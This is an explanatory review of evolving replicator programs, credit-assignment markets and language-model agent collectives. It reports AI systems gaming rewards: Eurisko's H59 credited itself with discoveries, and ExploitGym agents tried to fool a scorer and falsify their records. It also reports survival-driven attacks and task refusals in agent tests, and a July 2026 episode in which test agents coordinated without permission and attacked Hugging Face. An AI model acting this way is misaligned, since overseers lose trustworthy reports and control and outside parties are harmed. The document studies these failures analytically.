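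With the parasites gone, most programs were closely related, and Ray thought this helped the 61-instruction programs to evolve. Each of them relied on a marker at the end of the program just before it in memory, so it needed less code of its own. The 27-instruction cheats exploited this dependence.

No program in this series predicted what another would do. Each new type was an altered copy that happened to leave more copies, so the new types arose by the selection route, without any reasoning. Ray didn't design the parasites, the resistance to them or the cheats, but he did design the ancestor, the random changes and the rules of the computer. Two of those rules helped the parasites a good deal. One let programs run their neighbours' code. The other, used in the runs whose ecology Ray studied most closely, allocated processor time in a way that favoured short programs.

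Tierra as a whole had no goal that a parasite could frustrate. Parasites even seemed to make it more diverse. Ray started one run with 20 kinds of host, and only eight were left after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 16 kinds, including the parasite, remained after a run of similar length. The 61-instruction programs came closest to forming a whole, since they could reproduce only together. But Tierra copied them one at a time, so their groups never competed as units.

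### Replicators from random code

Because Ray wrote the ancestor, Tierra couldn't show where a replicator might come from. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it gets copied. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a replicator. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programming language had only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible bytes did nothing. The instructions could move two pointers, change a byte, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or repeat a loop.

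In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. Either half could change while the pair ran. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded them for copying.

Replicators nevertheless took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much more than random bytes do. When they switched off random mutations and fixed the order of pairings in advance, takeovers happened in about half the runs. Only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so replicators were rarely there from the start. Even when the researchers added a working replicator they had written themselves, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 per cent of the time.

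Whether replicators emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single instruction can copy itself to the neighbouring program, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They suspect that replicators rarely arise by chance in languages where even the shortest one is long, though a SUBLEQ variant with a 25-byte replicator also produced none.

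Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers corrected this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first one:

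| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs that run in pairs, as in the original soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The researchers had an advantage in the last row because they knew that copying is easier when the two pointers start exactly 64 bytes apart. They also generated entirely new random programs each time, whereas programs in the soup change gradually. But when they changed only one byte in 200 at each step, with the same mixture of bytes as in the last row, they still needed only 1.9 million programs.

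Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but they needed it to spread, because a program that can't write into others has nowhere to put its copies. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that copied too many previously separate pieces of code together. Replicators still arose but no longer took over. This suggests that designers of systems with many parts may find it easier to stop selfish code from spreading than from arising.

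The soup had no goal either. The researchers had deliberately left out any measure of success, so a replicator that overwrote every other program wasn't failing at a task or keeping the soup from doing one.

### When stealing stops paying

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave programs a way to harm one another that also used energy. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes and run as machine code for an old processor called the Z80. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and a partner. The two ran at the same time in shared memory, and each instruction used one unit. A program with more energy ran faster. If one had 60 units and its partner 20, for example, the first had a 75 per cent chance of carrying out the next instruction. Programs kept the energy they didn't use.

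There was no instruction for reproducing, so a program had to evolve code that wrote a copy of itself over its partner. The researchers did add an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but lost 20 per cent of it in the transfer.

Suppose that copying uses 11 units of energy and that each theft steals 10 units. The table shows how much energy a program gains or loses in a round, depending on what both programs do.

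| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

A program gains 8 units by stealing, no matter what its partner does, but if both steal, they end up with less than if neither does. Stealing stayed rare in these experiments, although standard models of evolution predict that it will win in this situation if programs meet at random and can't remember past partners. Jha and colleagues call the programs that don't steal "cooperative", even though these programs still reproduce by erasing their partners.

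One explanation is that stealing can use up the energy a program needs to copy itself. The researchers derive a condition for this:

2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*)

Here *ε* is the energy each program receives, *L* the number of operations needed to make a copy, *α* the share of stolen energy that reaches the thief, and *δ* the amount stolen per operation. The left side is the pair's fresh energy, and the right side is what the pair loses while one program copies itself and steals at every step. With *ε* = 24, *L* = 11 and *α* = 0.8, the thief runs out of energy before it finishes copying itself if *δ* is above about 16.8. This fits an experiment without mutations, in which stealing fell sharply when *δ* rose from 16 to 32. Programs that steal this much also resemble the strongest distorters in Scott and West's model, which harm their carriers too much to spread.

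But starvation can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers varied the efficiency and size of thefts. If 25 per cent of stolen energy reaches the thief, the formula predicts starvation for thefts above about 4.5 units. If 95 per cent reaches it, the limit is about 67 units, more than any theft they tried. Yet stealing stayed limited in both cases, with programs that stole making up about 21 per cent of the population in the first and 20 per cent in the second.

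Jha and colleagues think that the timing of reproduction matters too. They tested this in a simpler model, where each program either always cooperates or always steals, and programs with more energy are more likely to reproduce. Stealing took over when the energy gained in an encounter helped decide which program reproduced straight afterwards, but cooperation took over when only energy from before the encounter counted. Cooperation also took over when the programs reproduced first and interacted afterwards, because each then met its own copy, which has the same effect as high relatedness. When the timing could evolve too, cooperation took over unless two programs that stole from each other both gained energy overall, and even then many cooperators survived.

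The electricity company's script uses the order that favours stealing, because it copies workers according to the scores they have just earned. The script also does the copying for them, so a worker can waste the shared computing budget without losing the means to reproduce.

The results also depended on where energy was available. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations with random pairing collapsed into simple programs with little energy, while populations in which programs met only their neighbours kept their energy and evolved more complex code. In one variant, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs with more than 128 units received no free energy. Stealing spread through much of that population but no longer drained it, probably because a program that lost energy to a thief could qualify for free energy again.

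In another experiment, programs could earn energy by doing sums. Each could add a fixed number to its input, or add its input to its partner's. If both chose the joint sum, each earned 20 per cent more than if both had worked alone, but a program that worked alone while its partner did the joint sum earned the most. The populations came to favour the joint sum. Stealing rose for a while, then fell. When programs had to find their own way of passing numbers to each other, they solved far fewer joint sums.

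The sums gave the programs useful work, but the rewards still went to individual programs. Nobody required the population as a whole to produce a particular result, so these experiments show how competing programs can come to limit theft, but not whether they would serve a larger system.

### Language models that build their own offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether language models could reproduce and evolve. A model can copy the file that contains its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but such a copy is exact, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore gave small models a "genome", a piece of text that is also a program. Running the program trains a new model to recite the same text. The new model's recitation becomes the next genome, and any mistakes in it are the mutations.

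Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long and trained a model with about 1.2 million parameters. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others had fatal mistakes, such as saving the new model under the wrong name. Hintze then asked nine leading models to write their own genomes, and five succeeded. Two of seven smaller models with downloadable weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally did.

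To see whether selection could improve such models, Hintze started a population of 100 with a genome that copied itself badly. Each model had the same amount of computation and could use whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Most of the improvement came from two mutations, one that made the model larger and one that made it learn faster.

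In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how little computing their training took. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. As with the electricity company's withholding workers, the rule rewarded a measurement that no longer reflected what mattered.

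Hintze also studied what happens to parts of a genome that selection ignores. One genome contained 100 facts, and the model it trained could answer questions about all of them. Selection favoured accurate copying that used few resources, and the answers didn't affect it. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts had changed and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Hintze selected another lineage only for skill at a simple game of catching blocks. It played perfectly after 107 steps, but an early mutation had doubled the resources needed for copying. A goal that builders gave a self-copying system would presumably decay in the same way if it didn't affect how often the system was copied.

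This decay was not a case of parts working against the whole, because no line of the genome could copy itself separately from the rest and so spread while harming the genome. The block-catching lineage did have a goal, but Hintze assigned it by selecting the lineage for a task. Hintze and Claude had also designed the whole method of reproduction. The programs evolved better and more efficient copying, along with skill at the game.

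The same experiments suggest a limit to this kind of evolution. Selection favours accurate copying, and a language model, unlike an organism, can copy itself perfectly. A lineage that did so would stop evolving and keep whatever habits it had by then. Larger models also face a practical obstacle. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, teach a new model from its own output. This took billions of words and word fragments and days of computing. The new model received an almost exact copy of the genome but only part of the knowledge.

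### Agents that need energy to live

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* used language models that had already been trained on a great deal of text about life and death. Besides the reproduction experiment with plentiful food, the researchers put agents in situations where they might die. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 by finding food. The instructions did not tell agents to survive, but did tell them that they would die if their energy fell below zero and that they could share energy or "attack and kill" others to take theirs.

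In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. In another, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north, and warned that it would have to cross poison to get there and would "die soon" if it stepped on the poison. The table gives the results as percentages of trials.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was in a game | Carried out the treasure task despite the poison |
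|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

Without poison, every model except GPT-4o-mini always carried out the treasure task, so the danger changed what some of them did. But the results don't look like a single survival instinct that varies in strength between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials yet always went into the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away but mostly refused to cross. The samples also seem to have been very small, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each came from six trials. If so, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o's two attack rates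 would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Selection inside the simulation can't explain these results. The two-agent test ended before any lineage could form, and an agent had only 20 steps in the treasure test.

Reasoning probably played some part. Before one attack, an agent wrote that taking the other's energy might be the only way to survive. Refusing to cross the poison can also be sensible for an agent that cares only about the treasure, since it may die on the way. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and the test can't distinguish this motive from a wish to live for its own sake. Telling the agent that another would finish the job if it died would help to distinguish them. But the agents in the two-agent test had no task that required them to stay alive, so it is harder to explain why survival would have mattered to them.

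The researchers attribute the behavior to survival-minded habits that the models learned from human writing. The instructions do resemble the start of a survival story, and one agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Telling the agent that it was a player in a game may have changed the kind of story the model continued. However, replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests. Later training must also matter, because models that have presumably read much of the same human writing behaved very differently. Most plausibly, the models took the aim of surviving from human text and then reasoned, to varying degrees, about how to achieve it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

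In the treasure test, some agents abandoned their assigned goal, apparently to stay alive. But no larger system depended on the treasure, so the result shows agents refusing a dangerous job rather than parts working against a whole. To test whether parts would work against a whole, researchers would have to give self-copying parts a shared job and measure how well they do it separately from how often each part gets copied.

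## Problem-solving systems run as internal markets

Researchers can use several AI systems developed since about 1980 to test whether parts drift away from a shared job. These systems consist of many small programs that earn credit for helping to solve a problem, and the programs with the most credit act more often or leave more copies. Researchers can measure the quality of the solutions separately from the credit each program has collected. If a program's credit rises while the solutions get no better, something is wrong with the rule that assigns the credit.

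### A rule that took credit for discoveries

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields from number theory to chip design. It used rules of thumb called heuristics, which could also change one another and create new ones. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), each heuristic and concept had a score of up to 1,000, called its Worth. When other things were equal, Eurisko ran the heuristic with the higher Worth.

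The scores were useful when they were based on a real test. Eurisko designed fleets for a space-war game, and energy guns began with a Worth of 500. This fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to them. Eurisko's fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981, and a new fleet won in 1982 after the rules changed.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, and at first Lenat couldn't see what made it so good. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It could free-ride this way because it was able to edit the record that determined its reward.

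This kind of cheating was hard to stop because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that heuristics couldn't modify.

H59's trick kept its score high, but explaining a single trick doesn't require assuming a goal. Another heuristic led to its own deletion. It stated that all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be deleted, and it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

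### Passing credit back along a chain

Many problems take a long series of steps and give a reward only at the end, which makes it hard to know how much credit the early steps deserve. John Holland's classifier systems dealt with this by having rules pay one another. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain how they work in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each rule, or classifier, has a condition and a message. When the condition matches something on a shared list of messages, the rule makes a bid based on its "strength". The highest bidders post their messages, some of which cause actions, such as moving a robot one step. In a process Holland called the bucket brigade, the winners pay their bids to the rules active one step earlier, because those rules set up the situation.

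If a rule bids a fixed fraction *k* of its strength *S*, its strength after winning a turn is

*S* − *kS* + *P* + *R*

where *P* is what it receives from the next winners and *R* is any reward from outside. Suppose three rules act in sequence, each starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, and success pays 100 to the last rule. After one run, the last rule has a strength of 190 and the others still have 100. In the next run it bids 19, which raises the middle rule to 109. In the run after that, the middle rule bids 10.9, and the first rule rises to 100.9. Credit moves back one step per run. A rule's strength stops changing once its bid equals its average income, so bids gradually come to reflect what a turn is worth.

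In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) explain why this allowed free riding. Many of Holland's rules were active at once, and they usually shared any reward that arrived. A rule could therefore profit by being active at the right moment, even if its actions made the system perform worse. Kwee and colleagues add that Holland's scheme didn't conserve credit, so rules could gain strength that had not been paid for. According to Baum and Durdanovic, classifier systems never linked rules into chains that solved interesting problems.

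### Three bids and one reward

In the 1990s Eric Baum designed a stricter market called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices can coordinate people without a central planner. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) wrote that he aimed to give each agent a motive to improve the performance of the whole system. The agents are small programs that bid before each turn for the right to act, which only one can hold at a time. The winner buys the right from its previous owner, acts, and keeps whatever the task pays until it sells the right to the next winner.

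Suppose a task takes three steps and pays 100 when complete. Agent A can do the first step, B the second and C the third. They bid 20, 50 and 80 for their turns.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to the system | 50 from B | 30 |
| B | 50 to A | 80 from C | 30 |
| C | 80 to B | 100 from the task | 20 |

The gains add up to 80, which is the reward minus the 20 that A paid to the system. B never receives the reward, but it earns money because its work makes the next turn worth more to C.

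Suppose a useless agent, D, bids 81 and takes C's turn. If the task then ends in failure, D loses its whole bid. If C gets another chance and bids 80, D gets back 80 and loses 1. If the system instead split the 100 equally among all four agents, D would gain 25 for doing nothing. With 97 idle agents, everyone's share would be 1, and A, B and C would lose money if their computing time cost more than that.

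Undoing another agent's work doesn't pay either. Suppose agent E buys B's finished work for 81 and undoes it. The task is now back at the stage for which B bids 50, so E loses 31. B gains because it is paid twice for the same step. But even if B and E were working together, their combined gain would be 30, the same as B would have earned alone. They could profit from the trick only if the system created new money each time an agent did the middle step.

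### Conserved money and clear ownership

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this result to two principles. The first is that money is conserved, so when one agent pays another, the payer loses exactly what the other receives. The second is that everything has an owner, who can't be forced to sell. The owner can keep its property by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. If agents also make only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the outside world pays the whole system.

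The agents don't have to understand any of this. Hayek3, the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe in most detail, starts with random code, and agents that make bad trades go broke. An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy that starting capital, and typically takes a tenth of the copy's later profits. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns its remaining wealth to its creator. Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they use.

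The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack was a model, and the agents had to copy its colours onto another stack by moving one block at a time. They received a reward only if one of them declared the job done when the copy was correct. With a ready-made function that counted correct blocks, Hayek3's best run solved nearly 90 per cent of puzzles with a model stack 200 blocks high. Without that function, Hayek3 could solve puzzles with stacks of about 50 blocks. Other learning methods failed beyond eight blocks.

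Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on the largest puzzles and had developed a division of labour that nobody designed. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different series of moves, and the one that would add the most correct blocks bid the highest. "Closers" declared the job done.

Baum and Durdanovic then broke their own principles as a test. When they gave agents ways to create money, the agents learned to exploit these instead of solving hard problems. When the tax removed too much money, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In another version, they drew the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, so an owner could lose its property to a lower bidder. This version never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks.

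These runs are good evidence that the credit rule matters, because the rule changed while the kind of agent and the task stayed the same. They also show that Hayek's agents don't acquire the system's goal. Selection favours whatever behaviour makes money. Under the original rules this was usually solving the puzzle, but the agents did other things when those made money instead. By the working definition, an agent that pursues profit flexibly has an independent goal even in a market that works well, because it would keep pursuing profit if this harmed the whole.

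These markets need ownership as well as conservation of money. Kwee and colleagues note that an earlier design by Jürgen Schmidhuber conserved money but let agents steal it and use it in ways that didn't help the system. Markets can also exclude useful behaviour. Baum and Durdanovic found that a chain of agents is stable only if each is followed, on average, by a higher bid. A programmer might well want an expensive specialist to act before a cheap routine step, but the specialist would go broke in the market.

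### A second team's attempt

In 2001 Kwee and colleagues rebuilt the next version, Hayek4, which Baum and Durdanovic had reported could learn to solve block puzzles of any size. The rebuilt system differed in a few details, such as paying a fixed reward instead of paying more for larger puzzles.

When Kwee and colleagues supplied the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had published as a complete solution, the system worked reliably and reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. Progress slowed considerably when they then let agents have offspring, still without mutations. New agents automatically bid slightly more than all the others, so they always won their auctions. This probably disrupted agents that had been working well together.

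When Hayek had to find the rules itself, it typically stopped improving at stacks of five blocks. Kwee and colleagues suspected that larger puzzles made the economy unstable, and wrote that keeping Hayek stable "still seems to remain an art".

They had more success with a small maze that contained two places that looked identical but required opposite moves. They gave the agents one bit of shared memory, and after about 1,000 attempts the agents had learned to set it in advance so that the next agent to act could tell the two places apart. The population grew to 1,000 or more during the attempts, but only eight agents remained at the end. An agent that only wrote to memory never reached the food, but it earned money because later agents paid for the situation it left them. In the electricity company's forecaster, by contrast, a worker got no credit for helping its neighbours.

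### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Baum's market with language models. All the agents in a population run the same model with fixed weights and differ only in their instructions, which tell each agent when to offer to act and what to do if it wins. The winner of an auction pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the Hayek machine, and the last agent to act receives the reward for the task.

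Agents also pay a regular rent, so one that is never useful eventually goes bankrupt. The system replaces it with a new agent, made by slightly changing the instructions of one of the richest agents or by rewriting those of a failed agent to correct its mistakes. The system sets each new agent's bid just above the highest competing bid at its first opportunity, which guarantees it one trial. The bid never changes after that. If any agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' earlier wealth and repeats the task. This should limit the kind of disruption that Kwee and colleagues saw.

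Qi and colleagues deliberately limited what each agent could do. In the mathematics test, separate agents planned, calculated and checked, and each could write only a short text. In the financial test, each agent had just one of the four tools.

| Task | Market of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, answers correct | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
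| Financial research, answers correct | 60% in the main result, 52.5% on average | 45% for one agent with every tool |
| Scientific research, answers correct | 20% at best, 8.5% on average | 5% at best, 1.8% on average, for unrestricted agents that learn from one another |
| Chip design, energy use times delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Moving data between cloud services, cost (lower is better) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for a program that evolves code |

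The mathematics figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The limited agents started at 15.9 per cent and did far better in the market, but the market beat the unrestricted agent only in its best run and did worse on average. The financial and scientific tests had only 20 questions each, so the gap between 60 and 45 per cent is three questions. The results suggest that a market can turn weak specialists into a useful team, but they are weaker evidence that such a team beats a capable single agent.

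The auctions' contribution is also unclear. In the financial test, average accuracy fell from 52.5 to 48 per cent without auctions, a drop of less than one question. It fell to 33.5 per cent when the system stopped copying rich agents, and to 26 per cent when it stopped correcting failed ones. Most of the gain seems to have come from replacing and improving agents, with the market determining which ones were kept.

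To test whether an agent with every tool would take over, Qi and colleagues added one to the financial market. It multiplied briefly after about ten tasks and then shrank back to a single agent, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's instructions had filled up with general advice, whereas the specialists' had become more precise about the mistakes that mattered in their own work.

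In the scientific test, the descendants of one "executor", an agent that carries out the calculations, took part in nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Their instructions gradually came to include checks that separate verifiers had done before. An early success took ten turns, three of them by verifiers. A later one took three turns, and no verifier offered to act, although some were still in the population. This saved work without lowering the score on that task. But when a market pays only for the final answer, verifiers earn money for independent checks only if a later agent values them. Verifiers could therefore go bankrupt during a run of easy tasks and be missing when a hard one arrived.

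Qi and colleagues report no case like H59 and no collapse of the whole economy, but their design gave agents few chances to cheat. An agent couldn't change its own bid or edit its balance, and in some tasks only designated agents could act near the end, when the reward was due. The researchers also tried letting the language models choose their own bids, but fixed bids worked better. They relate this to Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles, in which agents pay high prices because they expect the next buyer to pay even more. The experiment therefore mostly tests selection, and gives little evidence about what would happen if the agents planned how to make money.

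### Cartels

Qi and colleagues also prove that an agent that always bids more than its turn is worth will eventually go bankrupt, if the same situations keep recurring and pay the same on average. The proof doesn't extend to groups that cooperate. Payments between members cancel out, so a cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders, and it may become a monopoly.

In the earlier example, suppose B and C work together, with C bidding only for work that B has marked. A rival that does the middle step equally well can't sell its result, so it goes bankrupt. With no competition left, B can lower its bid to A from 50 to 21. A's gain falls from 30 to 1, while B and C together gain 79 instead of 50. The task still pays 100, so the system's performance looks unchanged. But a better agent for the middle step can no longer enter the market, and if A's costs are above 1, A will go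 bankrupt too and the task will fail.

Agents can arrive at such arrangements without conspiring. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. One explanation is that the algorithms explored too little. Forcing them to try more prices moved the market back towards competition. A steady supply of newcomers may have the same effect on an internal market, if established agents are willing to buy from them.

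### Votes, loans and broken promises

Baum's agents had to trade by the rules of an auction. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked what language-model agents would do if they could work, vote and send one another resources but had no instructions about how to trade. They ran 24 small worlds with six agents each for up to 25 days. Agents started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little each time they used the model, and dropped out when they had none left. Each day there were three cybersecurity tasks, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the solutions.

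In a separate world without tasks, agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but never gave one another energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had tasks, agents made 86 energy transfers. Of these, 32 gave an agent enough energy to cover its next daily charge when it otherwise couldn't have. Some transfers were loans that the recipient returned.

In half of these 12 worlds, an elected leader decided who got the tasks. In the other half, agents held the same elections, but a program assigned the tasks at random. Letting leaders assign the tasks made the worlds more unequal, mainly in how much energy the agents had, and leaders gave themselves more of the work. But there were also fewer days when nobody assigned the tasks, and the longest time that any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter on average.

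The right to work was valuable, but agents couldn't buy it at auction, so some traded their votes for it. One candidate promised another agent a task in return for support, won the election, and gave the three tasks to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In a Hayek machine, the supporter would have received payment at the moment of sale and wouldn't have needed to rely on a promise.

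In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic, so that running out had no effect. Transfers fell to one, from 41 in comparable worlds, but agents made 36 promises of tasks and still competed for office. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents' efforts shifted from keeping one another going to controlling access to work. This is less certain because nearly all of the fall in transfers came from worlds with GPT models, while the whole rise in promises came from worlds with DeepSeek models, and there were only two symbolic worlds for each.

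These worlds had no joint task, so there was no larger system for an agent to harm by pursuing its own interests. But they show that agents can start bargaining over access to work without being told to. A designer who lets one component assign work to the others should therefore expect that position to become worth competing for.

### When the final reward is a poor measure

The experiments support rules under which a part is paid only by those that benefit from its work, and pays for what it uses. Sharing a reward among all the parts present breaks the link between payment and benefit, and so does any rule that lets parts create credit. The parts must also be unable to edit the accounts, since Baum's principles would not have stopped H59 if it had been able to increase its own balance.

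A market that follows all these rules still directs its parts only towards the final reward. Suppose an agent F learns to fool the program that checks whether the three-step task is complete. F bids 21 for the opening turn, submits a forged result and collects 100, gaining 79. Money is conserved and F owned the right to act, but A, B and C never get a turn, and the rent eventually bankrupts them. If the forgery works only after B's step, F can outbid C and pay B more than C did. A and B then profit from preparing the work for a forger, although neither has changed what it does. The better a market passes credit backwards, the faster it will organise the other parts around a fault in the checking program.

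Some harms never affect the reward. If the electricity company replaced its nightly script with an internal market, workers would no longer gain by making the forecast depend on them in a rerun. But if the market paid only for accuracy on ordinary nights, sharing readings would use computing time and earn nothing, so workers might still stop sharing. The company could make sharing profitable by switching off a few workers at random every night and paying for the accuracy of the remaining workers' forecast, but it would have to know about this weakness first. Hadfield and Koh compare the general problem to a contract that can't cover every possible situation.

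Markets can also fail when buyers can't tell good parts from bad ones. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few mutant machines copy themselves faster than normal ones, and nobody can reliably tell the two kinds apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all production goes into making more machines, and people are left with nothing to consume. Prices don't prevent this, because buyers can't pay less for a mutant they can't recognise.

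## Language-model agents that organised themselves in July 2026

The agents in Zhang and Shang's small worlds had permission to vote, trade and send messages, but in July 2026 a much larger group organised itself without permission. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

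OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a group with coordinators, rules and large joint projects. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

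### A common interest created by mistake

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, there are 198 tasks (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

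About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They all fetched software from one internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

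Within hours the agents could work out the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check this. (Words like "believed" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning and acted on.) Agents that had seen their flag too early called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find this in their records and fail them.

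This false belief gave agents with different tasks a common project, since a general way to deceive the scorer would help them all. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack, others to interfere with the scoring, and others to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked entries, all apparently small tests.

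The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. After a breakthrough on 11 July, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. Many of these agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
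| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents could have had the same reasons working alone. They found nothing at Hugging Face that let them fool the scorer, and by the end of 13 July they still had no general way to do it.

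### How the agents divided the work

The founder, which had been the first agent to ask for help, was running low on computing budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board, and the founder sent it a file of notes. This successor wrote that it should find a way to delegate instead of owning everything, and began to assign projects.

The investigators' figures suggest that the agents were organised more loosely than in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), which describes a sprawling hierarchy with this successor as its boss. While it was active, the successor sent about 10 per cent of all assignments. Its share fell from roughly 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as other agents took over coordinating the attack. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them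 on, and 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had at some point done work passed down from it. Of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half shared information or ideas and a quarter asked for something. Only about 5 per cent were announcements such as plans, claims to a task and orders to stop.

The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. An agent could place a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, or use a "veto" to block a proposed action. Some files had an "owner", the only agent allowed to change them. In one team, an owner's file disappeared and the owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

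These rules depended on knowing who had sent a message, but anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys so readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

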